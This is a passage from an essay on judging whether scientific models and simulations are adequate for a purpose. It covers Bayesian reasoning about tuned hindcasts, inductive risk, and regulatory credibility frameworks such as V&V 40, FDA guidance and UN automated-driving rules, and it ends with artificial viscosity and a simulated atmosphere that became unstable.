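Now suppose the modellers had already tuned the model to the same flood records. Tuning helps inadequate models match the records too, so their chance of matching might rise from 20 to 60 per cent. Then 30 of the 50 inadequate models match, and the probability of adequacy is only 45/75, or 0.60. The match is as close as before, but it is much weaker evidence of adequacy.

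An evaluator learns most from a test that an inadequate model would probably fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without assigning a hypothesis a prior probability. She asks whether the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Evaluators can make a test more severe by choosing conditions less like those used for tuning, as hydrologists do when they tune a model on wet years and test it on dry ones.

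### Using the same data twice

Modellers often want to use the same observations to tune a model and to confirm that it is adequate. The usual advice is to use different observations for each. The climate scientist Reto Knutti and colleagues reported a concern that researchers were using the same datasets to develop, evaluate and rank climate models.

Using the same data to tune and test a model can reasonably be defended. Under Bayes' rule, the strength of the evidence depends only on how probable the match would be if the model were adequate and if it were inadequate, not on whether the modellers had already seen the data. In the example above, tuning weakened the evidence, but the match still raised the probability of adequacy from 0.50 to 0.60.

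Fitting a straight line to some points shows when double use is legitimate. A line has two adjustable numbers, its slope and its height, so it can pass through any two points. A perfect fit to two points is therefore no evidence that the relationship is straight. But a line that passes close to ten points is good evidence, even if all ten were used to choose its slope and height, because most curved relationships would not have allowed such a fit.

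A close fit is not evidence for a model with enough adjustable numbers to fit any data it is given. A polynomial with ten of them can pass through any ten points with different x-values, whatever relationship produced them. Taylor and colleagues compare a cubic curve with a higher-order polynomial that follows some noisy data more closely. The cubic may well be the better guide to the system, because the higher-order curve is partly following the noise.

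The SLOSH team tuned a single drag value to 43 storms. This case resembles the line fitted to ten points, because one number could not have matched all 43 storms well unless the rest of the model was roughly right.

Those who want to keep tuning data and test data separate can reply that few simulations are this simple. A large model has many adjustable settings, and its developers may also have chosen its equations with the observations in mind. Nobody can then say whether an inadequate model would have matched the data with a probability of 0.2 or 0.6. Testing against data the modellers have never used avoids this problem, as long as they don't use the result to retune the model.

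Both arguments are compatible with Bayes' rule. They differ on how well people can estimate the effect of tuning. When people can estimate it, as when one setting is tuned to many storms, the strict rule wastes evidence that may be scarce. Otherwise, an evaluator should give the tuned match little weight and look for new data.

### Combining the evidence

Haasnoot and colleagues answered yes to a series of questions about the model's design and performance and concluded that it was fit for screening and ranking policies. Parker points out that they did not explain why these answers together were sufficient, a step she says evaluators often leave implicit.

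In principle, Bayes' rule could combine the evidence, with evidence from construction helping to set the initial probability. If the evaluator of the flood model had started at 10 per cent because the model omitted something important, the untuned hindcast would have raised the probability only to 33 per cent. A starting probability of 80 per cent would have risen to 95.

If a second hindcast is as informative as the first and independent of it, matching both would raise the probability that the model is adequate from an initial 50 per cent to 95 per cent. But tests are often not independent. Suppose two hindcasts cover the same river in similar years, and any inadequate model that matches the first will match the second for the same reason. The second match then adds almost no evidence of adequacy. A long list of successful tests can therefore provide much less evidence than its length suggests.

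In practice, people rarely have these probabilities. Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) address this problem for long-term climate projections in *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections*. They note that scientists most often evaluate climate models by their "fit", meaning how well the results match observations and agree with those of other models. They think climate modellers have paid too little attention to how one argues from a model's fit to its adequacy for projections.

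Knutti (2017) points out that scientists can easily measure, for example, the difference between simulated and observed rainfall, but have no agreed way to convert that measurement into a measure of how good the model's projections will be. Weather forecasters can learn how good their forecasts are by comparing them with the weather day after day, but climate scientists have no such record for the end of the century. If one model's rainfall error is half another's, scientists don't know how much more to trust its projection for 2100.

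Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn set out general considerations for arguing that a model is adequate for a prediction. They treat these as premises of a non-deductive argument, so the conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. A good fit is therefore a reason for confidence that other information can strengthen or weaken. Parker compares this to Bayesian reasoning without the numbers and notes that the three say little about how to weigh the considerations against one another.

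Without such weights, two careful evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model is adequate. If they state their arguments, they can at least see where they differ. For instance, one may think a hindcast is strong evidence, while the other suspects that tuning produced the match.

A conclusion that a model is adequate applies only to the use evaluated. Haasnoot and colleagues recommend using a fast model to narrow the options, then a more complex one for detail. Complex models can also stop being adequate. The Dutch have repeatedly updated their detailed National Water Model over several decades to meet new requirements, and Mens (2021) reports that stakeholders increasingly find it "too slow and too complex" and question whether it is still fit for purpose.

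### When there is little to test against

Astronomers who simulate galaxy formation can rarely test their simulations directly. Galaxies are roughly 30,000 to 300,000 light years across and take billions of years to form. Kadowaki observes that watching one galaxy through a telescope for the whole of human history would show barely a snapshot of its life. Dark matter, gas, exploding stars and magnetic fields all affect one another as a galaxy forms, and some of the processes involved are too small for a simulation to compute directly. A simulated galaxy may look right today even if the simulation got its history wrong.

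Kadowaki proposes that scientists in this situation rely on a collection of models. Scientists can compare models that use different methods but cover some of the same conditions. When two models disagree about the same conditions, at least one is wrong, and scientists can look for the cause. One method may produce numerical errors in those conditions, or one model may omit a process that matters. A third model may help decide between them.

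His main example is a 2007 comparison by Oscar Agertz and colleagues of two types of program that simulate the gas in galaxies. One type treats the gas as a large number of particles, and the other divides space into a grid and computes the gas in each cell. The comparison led researchers to investigate how each type handles the instabilities that mix gases together. As a result, they came to understand the role of this mixing in galaxies better and developed better programs.

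The philosopher Marie Gueguen doubts that comparing programs can show that simulations are reliable. Disagreement between very different programs is hard to interpret, and very similar programs may share the same errors, so their agreement proves little. She supports this with AQUILA and AGORA, two large projects that compared many programs for simulating galaxies.

Kadowaki accepts her conclusion about large projects of that kind, but replies that small comparisons designed to investigate a particular difference have been more successful. He adds that no single comparison has to find every error, as long as scientists keep finding some. He concedes that nothing guarantees they will find the disagreement they need, but says ordinary experiments have the same limitation.

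His reply works better for disagreement than for agreement. A disagreement proves that something is wrong, even if nobody yet knows what, but models could agree because they share a flaw. Climate scientists face a similar difficulty when they treat one model's output as if it were the real climate and test how well a method that combines the other models predicts it. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) reports critics' objection that all the models differ from the real climate and share some limitations, so success in this test justifies only limited confidence.

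Kadowaki claims that if scientists keep finding and correcting errors in this way, they have good reason to think that later models are more adequate than earlier ones. But Parker's definition of adequacy requires a model to be very likely to achieve its purpose, and a model could improve for decades without meeting that standard. For some purposes, such as learning which processes affect the shape of a galaxy, steady improvement may be enough. Someone who needs a prediction to be right 95 times in 100 still needs evidence about how often the model is right.

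## Who fixes the purpose and how much evidence is enough

Someone has to decide that a forecast must be right 95 times in 100, and that 59 successful trials are enough evidence that it will be. The trials don't determine either number. The model's purpose has to be chosen first, and Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, hold that the user chooses it. The solar system existed for billions of years before the physicist Niels Bohr used it as a model of the atom. Similarly, a computer model is for predicting tomorrow's weather, rather than the climate at the end of the century, because its user wants to use it that way.

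Winsberg and Harvard compare models with subway maps. A subway map can straighten the lines and ignore distances, because passengers mainly want to know which trains to take. But if it shows two nearby stations as a single dot, passengers will expect to change lines there without leaving the system. Winsberg and Harvard use the term "representational decisions" for choices about what to represent and how. Modellers make many of these decisions before they test anything, so a model built for one group of users may already be unsuitable for another.

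Several groups have a claim to set the purpose of a model used in a public decision. A mayor may want a storm surge model that rarely causes an unnecessary evacuation, while residents without cars may care most about an early warning. Winsberg and Harvard conclude that modellers need ways to manage such value judgments, possibly including public participation. The Dutch team that modelled the Rhine delta worked with stakeholders to define what would make the model adequate. According to Lusk and Elliott, the team accepted inaccuracies that were too small to matter to the decision.

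### The cost of a mistake

Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that people should be surer of a claim before accepting it when a mistake would be more serious. One of his examples was the claim, based on a sample, that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A manufacturer needs less evidence for this if the buckles will hold up trousers than if they will restrain people in a car crash.

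Simple decision theory makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that a model is adequate, A the cost of using an inadequate model and R the cost of rejecting an adequate one. Using the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Using it is therefore better when:

p > A / (A + R)

If wrongly using the model is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the model only needs to be more likely adequate than not. If wrongly using it is 9 times as bad, the probability that it is adequate must exceed 90 per cent. The hindcast in the earlier flood example raised that probability from 50 to 82 per cent, which is enough only if wrongly using the model is less than 4.5 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. That ratio depends on how bad people think a flooded town is compared with an unnecessary dike, and the flood records contain no information about it.

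The philosopher Heather Douglas applied the argument to experiments on dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products. Researchers expose some animals to dioxins and check whether they develop cancer significantly more often than unexposed animals. A strict threshold for significance produces more false negatives, which make dioxins look safer than they are and lead to weak regulation, while a lenient one produces more false positives, which lead to needless costs for industry. With a fixed number of animals, researchers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so Douglas argued that the choice of threshold should depend on how one values the consequences of each error.

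### Putting the purpose into the claim

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that people use the same claim for many purposes. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. Since a mistake would be worse for the child, a scientist who follows Rudner might have to accept and reject the claim at the same time.

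Lusk and Elliott solve this problem by making the purpose part of the claim. They would ask whether the finding that the buckles are sound is adequate for making trouser belts and, separately, for making seat belts. A scientist can answer yes to one and no to the other without contradiction. Similarly, evidence about dioxins may be adequate for a company screening the by-products of a new process but inadequate for an agency regulating a process already in wide use.

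They also use the idea to clarify a dispute about whether values can override evidence. California once tested a method of assessing chemicals that was much faster than the standard one but made slightly more false positives and false negatives. Elliott and Daniel McKaughan had argued that the faster method gave better protection, because the standard method left toxic chemicals on the market while they awaited assessment.

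In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 unassessed chemicals are toxic. The standard method assesses 10 a year and is right 95 per cent of the time, while the expedited method assesses all 100 in a year and is right 90 per cent of the time. In the first year, the standard method identifies about 3 toxic chemicals. The expedited method identifies 27, but it also wrongly labels 7 harmless ones as toxic.

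Lusk and Elliott say that speed does not override accuracy here, because effective regulation requires enough of both. This describes the case better than saying that speed overrides accuracy. But people who disagree about whether catching 24 more toxic chemicals is worth wrongly classifying 7 harmless ones as toxic will then disagree about what makes regulation effective.

### Keeping values out of the assessment

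Many philosophers and scientists hold that only considerations bearing on truth should affect whether scientists accept a claim, a view known as the value-free ideal. Gregor Betz defends it as a way to protect democratic institutions and personal autonomy. If scientists let their own values decide which claims to accept, they influence policy in a way that voters can neither see nor reverse. Robert Hudson argues that scientists can assess claims without considering the moral or political consequences.

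Jeffrey proposed that scientists report how probable a claim is and leave others to act on it. In the formula above, the scientist would supply p, and each user would supply A and R. A hospital and a farmer could then make different decisions from the same report about a flood model, and the scientist would not have to choose between their interests.

Rudner had already replied to this idea. A scientist who reports a probability of 82 per cent has accepted that 82 is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. In the flood example, the figure depended on an estimate that an inadequate model would match the records 20 per cent of the time. If that estimate were 40 per cent, the probability of adequacy would be 69 per cent.

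A defender of the value-free ideal can tell the evaluator to report the whole range, from 69 to 82 per cent. That is good advice when the uncertainty comes from a few known estimates, but it is much harder to follow when the uncertainty comes from hundreds of representational decisions inside a simulation, because nobody reruns the model with every alternative. Scientists can still keep their preferences from counting as evidence, and Douglas agrees that they should, since wanting a model to be adequate doesn't make it adequate.

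Lusk and Elliott suggest a compromise in which values enter through the stated purpose, including the success rate that counts as "very likely", so that scientists can assess the resulting claim of adequacy purely for its truth. They expect critics to reply that inductive risk also affects the assessment of that claim, and the critics would be right. Evaluators need 59 successful trials to be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, and 90 to be 99 per cent confident of the same claim. Writing the purpose into the claim therefore settles the required success rate, but someone still has to choose the confidence level.

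### When data producers and users are different people

Lusk and Elliott's solution requires someone who knows the purpose, but the people who generate data may not know how others will use them. Wallis bases her challenge to Bokulich and Parker's account of data models on this problem. Data models here are processed data, such as rainfall records corrected for the effect of wind. Her case comes from microbiome bioinformatics, the computational study of communities of microbes. She also proposes distinguishing three meanings of "data model".

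In an invented example from the same field, a laboratory sequences DNA from people's guts and produces a table of the bacteria it finds. To remove errors, it deletes every sequence that appears only once. The table suits researchers comparing the common bacteria of healthy and sick people. Years later, someone downloads it to search for a rare species whose only sequence the laboratory deleted. The laboratory could not have assessed the table for a purpose it had never heard of, and the later user may not know about the deletion.

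Bokulich and Parker offer a partial answer by distinguishing data that would succeed in a particular use from data that a user could use successfully with the resources available to her. Rain gauges collect too little water in high wind, so their records might give annual rainfall to within 10 per cent but not 5. A meteorologist who also has wind records and a reliable correction formula could reach 5 per cent with the same gauge data. On this view, the producers don't have to foresee every purpose. They can publish metadata describing how they made the data and let users judge whether the data are adequate for their purpose.

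This works only if the necessary information survives. A later user can learn from a note that sequences were deleted, but can't recover them from it. The laboratory also has to decide what to keep before any later user exists. A defender could say the laboratory's purpose is to serve many unknown users, but that purpose gives little guidance beyond keeping data accurate, detailed and well documented. Bokulich and Parker themselves say high-fidelity data tend to be adequate for a broad range of purposes. Wallis's challenge therefore seems stronger against using adequacy to guide producers than against using it to guide users.

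### Writing the purpose into rules

Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the company that submits a simulation to state its use. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for assessing simulations of medical devices. "V&V" stands for verification and validation. The process, which *In silico trials* sets out, has four main stages before the testing begins:

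1. **Question of interest:** The company states the decision it has to make about the device.
2. **Context of use:** It states the role and scope of the model in answering that question. This is narrower than Parker's idea of a context.
3. **Model risk:** It assesses the possibility that relying on the model will lead to a harmful decision. According to *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, this depends on the model's influence compared with other evidence, and on the consequences of a wrong decision.
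4. **Credibility goals:** It decides how rigorous each check must be, in proportion to the risk.

The company then verifies and validates the model and examines what the standard calls applicability. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists two factors for applicability: whether the quantities measured in the tests are relevant, and whether the tests themselves are relevant to the context of use. A model that matches laboratory results perfectly can score badly on applicability if the laboratory conditions differ from those in a patient.

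*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), a final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), builds on the standard and covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. Pathmanathan (2024) explains the guidance's nine steps in a webinar with the same title. A suitable question of interest is whether the device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst loading its makers expect. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.

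V&V 40 implicitly assumes that companies will validate a model against well-controlled laboratory tests planned for the purpose. The FDA accepts eight categories of evidence, which also include results from living subjects, comparisons with populations, and evidence from calibration (tuning the model). For each piece of evidence, the company defines grades of rigour and chooses one as its target. For laboratory tests, the grades might be a single sample, several samples, and a statistically relevant number.

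Before collecting evidence, the company explains why the evidence it plans to collect will be sufficient, and the FDA recommends submitting this plan for discussion. Afterwards, the company judges adequacy again from the results. If it has missed a goal, it can still argue that the model is adequate, for example because the predictions are far from the safety threshold.

The FDA does not specify how much credibility a submission needs, so its guidance leaves Rudner's problem to judgment. But it makes companies give their reasons, and companies that follow the recommended order commit themselves before seeing the results. This matters because a company saves money if it understates the risk.

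*Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* assessed a simulation of wear in artificial knees against the ASME and FDA criteria. It found the simulation credible for uses with low to medium model risk, but only in one of the control modes tested.

### One stent model under two contexts of use

A stent is a small mesh tube that holds an artery open. Each heartbeat bends it slightly, and over years the metal may crack. In this invented example, a company simulates three sizes of stent and computes peak strains of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.42 per cent. Strain measures how far the metal stretches, and this metal survives repeated strains of up to 0.50 per cent.

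The company could use the model to choose which size to test in the laboratory, then use the laboratory result to decide whether to sell the stents. Or it could sell them based on the simulation alone. A fractured stent would be equally harmful either way, but the model has much more influence over the decision when there is no laboratory test.

| | Choosing which size to test | Replacing the test |
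|---|---|---|
| What the model must get right | Which size has the highest strain | Whether every size stays below 0.50 per cent |
| Influence on the decision | Partial, since a test follows | Almost total |
| Error that would mislead | One that changes the ranking | True strain more than 19 per cent above the computed value |
| Suitable evidence | Measurements showing similar errors across sizes | Accurate strains from a statistically relevant number of stents, plus an estimate of the remaining uncertainty |

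If the true strains are all 20 per cent higher than the computed ones, they are 0.36, 0.41 and 0.504 per cent. The company would still pick the right size to test, and a sufficiently long test would expose the problem. Without the test, the company would conclude from the computed strain of 0.42 per cent that the stent was safe, and sell a product that can fracture.

Choosing a size to test still requires some evidence. If the model understated the strain in the middle size by much more than in the largest, the company might not test the size most likely to break. If the largest size's computed strain is correct, the ranking would change only if the middle size's true strain were more than about 24 per cent above its computed value. Measurements on a few stents of each size might be enough to rule that out, but they would not show that the stents are safe without a test.

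### AI models in drug submissions

The 2023 guidance excludes models that learn only from data. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a similar process for some of these models in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The draft covers AI models that produce information for decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, including biological products. It does not cover drug discovery or internal tasks, such as drafting a submission, that don't affect patients or the reliability of studies.

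The first three of the FDA's seven steps, which it adapted from V&V 40, are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess model risk. The company then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations, and determines whether the model is adequate for its context of use. A trained model gets from its data much of what a stent model gets from physical laws, so the plan has to describe the data and the training as well as the evaluation.

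The FDA says the data should be relevant and reliable. Among other things, they should represent enough of the right patients and be traceable to their origin. Companies may use patient registries or social media, which other people created for other reasons, so the separation Wallis describes can reappear in a submission even when the company has stated its purpose exactly.

The draft is non-binding, and a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Assessment in Drug Development* (2026), still described it as a draft in October 2026. The guide also notes that a person's power to override the model is not enough to make the risk low. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach throughout a product's life (Al-Faruque, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*,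 2026).

### Operating domains for automated cars

Regulators of automated driving restrict the purpose by restricting the conditions in which a system may drive, such as the type of road, speed and weather. They call these conditions its operational design domain. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, at first allowed speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. In 2022 UN regulators raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour.

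A change of domain can make earlier evidence insufficient. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 kilometres an hour and about 130 metres to stop from 130 kilometres an hour. A simulation that reproduces what the car's sensors detect at up to 50 metres may be adequate for testing emergency stops at the lower speed but is inadequate at the higher one.

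Under the regulation, manufacturers may use simulation, especially for situations that are difficult to stage on a track or in traffic. They must demonstrate the tool's scope, its validity for the situation in question and how its results compare with physical tests. Under the broader UN guidelines on validating automated driving, manufacturers should show what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces data, whether its data and algorithms are sound and how well it suits the system's operating domain. They should also show what training its users need.

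An operating domain protects people only if the car stays inside it. A lane-keeping system has to detect when its permitted conditions are ending and prompt the driver to take over, so manufacturers need evidence about how it behaves at the edge of the domain as well as in the middle.

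## Approximations trusted because they have worked before

A company can stretch a few stents in a laboratory and compare them with its simulation, but an astronomer can't run a similar test on an exploding star. Eric Winsberg uses the term "sanctioning" for the process of justifying belief in simulation results that nobody can check directly against the world. He argues, in part, that a simulation is more credible if its builders used techniques that have worked before. Some of these techniques rest on assumptions known to be false.

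### Theory guides a simulation without determining it

Winsberg (1999), in *Sanctioning Models*, observed that philosophers had mostly studied how scientists justify theories, and much less how they apply them. People who build a physics simulation usually start from a theory they already accept. The storm surge model SLOSH, for example, starts from Newton's laws and is not used to test them. The open question is whether the water heights it calculates deserve as much trust as those laws.

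Winsberg thinks a simulation does not automatically inherit the trust we place in its underlying theory. The team behind SLOSH, a storm-surge model, used Newton's laws to guide its simplifications, but the laws did not determine them. Observations provide only part of the missing support, because people mostly simulate things for which data are scarce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker objected that Winsberg's account suits physics better than the social sciences, where modellers often have no accepted theory to start from.

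In *Models of Success versus the Success of Models* (2006), Winsberg argued that the rest of the credit comes from the techniques themselves. He had compared them with laboratory instruments in 2003. The philosopher Ian Hacking had pointed out that biologists trusted microscopes long before anyone had a correct theory of how they form images. Hacking called laboratory sciences "self-vindicating" because scientists adjust their theories, instruments and methods of analysis over time until they fit one another. Winsberg thinks simulation techniques earn trust in a similar way, through long use.

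His main example is artificial viscosity, which programmers use to simulate shock waves.

### Why a shock wave breaks a grid calculation

When something pushes a gas faster than sound travels through it, the gas ahead cannot begin to move away beforehand, so it piles up in a thin front called a shock wave. Pressure, density and temperature jump across this front. In ordinary air the front is less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick, a few times the distance a molecule travels between collisions.

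A grid program estimates how steeply the pressure changes from the difference between neighbouring points. If the pressure rises by 10 atmospheres across a shock and the points are 1 centimetre apart, the program computes a slope of 10 atmospheres per centimetre. With points half a centimetre apart it computes 20, and with points a quarter of a centimetre apart it computes 40. In a smooth flow the estimate would approach a fixed value as the grid became finer. Here it keeps growing until the cells are thinner than the shock, which would take about 100,000 cells per centimetre.

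In a real shock, viscosity (the internal friction of the gas) and heat conduction turn some of the energy of motion into heat. The simplest equations for a gas leave out both processes. When a program solves these equations on a grid, the energy that should have become heat makes the points behind the shock front oscillate instead.

The mathematician John von Neumann met this problem in 1944, when he devised one of the first such calculations. He pictured the gas as weights joined by springs and thought the oscillations represented heat, so the averages would still be right. Morgan and Archer (2021), in *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods*, report that this worked for weak shocks, but in strong ones the oscillations were often twice as large as the average pressure. At Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb, the physicist Tony Skyrme treated the shock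 as a moving boundary inside the grid and calculated the jump across it separately. His 63-step procedure was too complicated for the laboratory's punch-card machines, so people worked it out on desk calculators and inserted the results by hand.

### The false viscosity

Another physicist, Rudolf Peierls, suggested an easier method in a letter to von Neumann in March 1944. Since viscosity gives a real shock its thickness, one could pretend that the gas was far more viscous than it is, and the front would become thick enough for the grid. Robert Richtmyer worked out the method in 1948, and von Neumann and Richtmyer (1950), in *A Method for the Numerical Calculation of Hydrodynamic Shocks*, published it. In its modern form, the program adds an extra pressure q to the real one:

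q = cρ(Δx)²(∂u/∂x)² where the gas is being compressed

q = 0 everywhere else

Here ρ is the gas density, Δx is the grid spacing, ∂u/∂x is the rate at which the speed changes from place to place, and c is a number the user chooses.

The grid spacing times the rate of change is the difference in speed between neighbouring points. In ordinary wind that difference might be 1 metre a second. With c = 2 and air of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, q is 2.4 pascals, which is negligible beside atmospheric pressure of about 100,000 pascals. In a strong shock the difference might be 300 metres a second, which makes q 216,000 pascals.

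The extra pressure, q, regulates the thickness of the front. If the front steepens, the difference in speed between neighbouring points grows, and q grows with the square of that difference and pushes the points apart. If the front spreads out, q fades, and the front steepens again because sound travels faster in the hot gas behind it and catches up. According to *Artificial Viscosity* (Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning, 2022), the front settles at 3 or 4 cells thick when c is about 2. On a grid of 1-centimetre cells, that is about 100,000 times too thick.

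Richtmyer used the square so that strong and weak shocks would have about the same thickness. Let U be the change in speed across the shock and w its thickness. A strong shock raises the pressure by an amount proportional to ρU². For q to be of similar size, cρ(Δx)²(U/w)² must be roughly proportional to ρU². U cancels, so the thickness depends only on c and the grid spacing. Real viscous friction is proportional to U/w, not its square, so U would not cancel.

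The technique changed after 1950. *On shock capturing in smoothed particle hydrodynamics* (2024) reproduces the original formula, in which q becomes negative when the gas expands. The physicist Marshall Rosenbluth later suggested switching q off during expansion. The squared term also left some oscillations behind the shock, and in 1955 Rolf Landshoff, at Los Alamos, added a second term proportional to the rate of change. Most programs now use both terms.

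### Reliability without truth

Scientific realists hold that a theory's success is a reason to think it at least approximately true. Winsberg offers artificial viscosity as a counterexample, a case of what he calls "reliability without truth". People have used it successfully on a wide range of problems, but it isn't even roughly a true account of any fluid. It depends on the spacing of the simulation's grid, and the viscosity of a real gas does not.

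Vorticity confinement is a similar technique. A simulation on a coarse grid smears out whirls in a fluid much faster than real friction does, so the swirling air behind a helicopter's rotor blades disappears too soon. The engineer John Steinhoff dealt with this by adding a force, not present in real air, that pushes the spin back toward the centre of each whirl.

A realist can reply that artificial viscosity works because of the true parts of the model. Imagine moving along with the shock. Gas of density ρ₀ and negligible pressure flows into the front at speed v₀, and gas of density ρ₁ and pressure p₁ flows out at speed v₁. In a steady front nothing accumulates, so the mass, momentum and energy flowing in must equal those flowing out:

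- **Mass:** ρ₀v₀ = ρ₁v₁
- **Momentum:** ρ₀v₀² = p₁ + ρ₁v₁²
- **Energy:** v₀²/2 = v₁²/2 + [γ/(γ − 1)] p₁/ρ₁

The number γ describes how the gas stores heat. It is 5/3 for a gas of single atoms, such as helium, and 1.4 for air at ordinary temperatures.

Let r be the density ratio ρ₁/ρ₀. Conservation of mass gives v₁ = v₀/r, and conservation of momentum then gives p₁ = ρ₀v₀²(1 − 1/r). Putting both into the energy equation and dividing by v₀²(1 − 1/r) leaves:

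(1 + 1/r)/2 = γ/[(γ − 1)r]

so that

r = (γ + 1)/(γ − 1)

A strong shock makes helium (γ = 5/3) four times as dense and air (γ = 1.4) six times as dense, as long as the air does not get hot enough to change γ. These ratios do not depend on viscosity, because the speed of the gas is uniform on either side of the front and q is therefore zero there. Inside the front, q affects only how the gas gets from one state to the other. The programmer has to include q in the energy equation as well as the momentum equation. Otherwise the kinetic energy that q removes would vanish instead of becoming heat, and the shocked gas would come out too cold.

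This reply is stronger because the inventors relied on the same reasoning. Physicists had known since William Rankine's work in 1870 that the jump does not depend on viscosity. Richtmyer showed in 1948 that his false term preserved it, and *Astrophysical Smooth Particle Hydrodynamics* (2009) lists this among the requirements that guided him and von Neumann. The two men had almost no record of success. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning found fewer than 20 calculation steps in Richtmyer's reports, which Irene Stegun apparently did by hand, and the 1950 paper contains no simulations.

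Landshoff's term is better evidence for Winsberg's view than the squared term, which had good theoretical support from the start. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning judge Landshoff's theoretical argument "substantially incorrect", partly because it implies that no kinetic energy becomes heat in the shock. Programmers kept his term anyway, mainly because his simulations worked.

Winsberg seems right that people can reasonably rely on a component they know to be false. The artificial viscosity method needs one to give a stable answer, so a defender of Winsberg could add that the true parts of the model don't produce its success alone. But Skyrme's method gives the same jump without artificial viscosity, as the conservation laws imply, so the realist has the better explanation of why the false component works. That explanation also limits what people can rely on it for. Conservation fixes the jump and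 the speed of the shock, but not the thickness of the front or the conditions inside it. In the simulation, those depend on the grid and the user's choice of c, so a chemist couldn't use them to learn how gases react within the front.

The realist also has to find a new explanation for each technique. Steinhoff's original force does not conserve momentum exactly, although he and his colleagues later produced a version that does. Even with that version, the user has to choose how strongly the force holds a whirl together, and conservation doesn't determine the right strength. Trust in a simulated rotor wake therefore depends much more on comparison with measurements than trust in a simulated shock does.

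### Could the false term be true after all?

Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning go further than the realist needs to. They assume that the ordinary fluid equations hold at every point in a cell, and ask what equations then describe the average state of the gas in it. The average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. For example, if half the gas in a cell moves at 1 metre a second and half at 3, the average speed is 2, whose square is 4, but the average of the squares is 5. Equations for the averages therefore need correction terms, one of which has the same form as artificial viscosity, including its dependence on the square of the cell's width.

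On this view, the term represents momentum that unresolved motions carry between cells, so it is no longer a fiction. It depends on the grid because the averages do.

The agreement is incomplete, however. In Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning's equations the correction corresponds to c = 1/4, while programmers usually choose about 2. Their theory also does not account for Landshoff's term, which they regard as a crude remedy for numerical errors. And they assume that the flow is smooth at small enough scales for ordinary fluid equations to hold, although they point out that those equations are inaccurate inside a real shock. The derivation gives some reason to think that the squared term is more than a trick, but people had relied on the term for decades before anyone derived it.

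### Where artificial viscosity goes wrong

William Noh, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, spent much of his career studying the errors that artificial viscosity causes. His 1987 paper, *Errors for calculations of strong shocks using an artificial viscosity*, calls the method "tremendously useful" but reports errors of around 100 per cent in some calculations.

In Noh's test, a cold gas with density 1 and γ = 5/3 flows at speed 1 into a rigid wall. The gas stops at the wall, and a shock moves back through the oncoming gas. In the exact solution, the stopped gas has density 4 and the shock moves away from the wall at speed 1/3. This agrees with conservation of mass. In one unit of time, the shock covers a region 1/3 wide, which then holds 4 × 1/3 = 4/3 units of gas. The region held 1/3 at first, and 1 more unit has flowed in.

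A program with artificial viscosity gets most of this right, but the few cells next to the wall come out too hot, an error programmers call wall heating. The pressure there is about right, and since pressure is proportional to density times temperature, the density must be too low. If the gas is a third too hot, its density is 3 instead of 4.

The calculation of the jump assumed a steady front with uniform gas on both sides. When the gas first hits the wall, that front hasn't formed yet. It builds up over several cells, and in the meantime the false viscosity heats those cells by the wrong amount. The error stays there because the simulated gas doesn't conduct heat. This can happen even when the program conserves mass, momentum and energy perfectly.

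A finer grid makes the hot region narrower but no cooler. Von Neumann and Richtmyer said that a fine enough grid makes the influence of their terms as small as one likes. But the grid cells set the only length scale in Noh's test, so halving them produces the same solution at half the size, with the gas at the wall just as hot. *Errors when shock waves interact due to numerical shock width* shows that the same type of error arises whenever shocks meet, not only at walls.

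Noh also studied uneven grids. The front is always a few cells thick, so its width changes as it passes from small cells to large ones. The front is then no longer steady, so the conservation argument doesn't guarantee the right jump.

He proposed adding artificial heat conduction to the artificial viscosity, so that the excess heat could spread. In *Artificial viscosity Q errors for strong shocks and more-accurate shock-following methods* (1985), this gave better results than artificial viscosity alone, as did a method with no artificial viscosity. Margolin and Lloyd-Ronning say that few programs use artificial heat conduction today, although their theory implies a term like it.

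### Keeping a simulated atmosphere stable

In 1956 the meteorologist Norman Phillips produced the first simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation that looked like real weather maps. The simulation blew up after about a month of simulated time, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Arakawa's Computation Device*. Shorter time steps did not solve the problem, according to notes from San José State University.

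Phillips explained that short waves appear on the grid as longer ones. The wind carries its own variations along, so the equations multiply waves together, which creates shorter waves. Suppose the grid points are 1 unit apart. Waves of lengths 4 and 2 combine to make a wave of length 4/3, because 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The grid cannot represent any wave shorter than 2 units. At the grid points, the wave of length 4/3 has the same values as a wave of length 4, so the program treats it as the longer wave. Energy goes to the wrong waves at every step, builds up in the shortest ones the grid can represent and eventually destroys the calculation.

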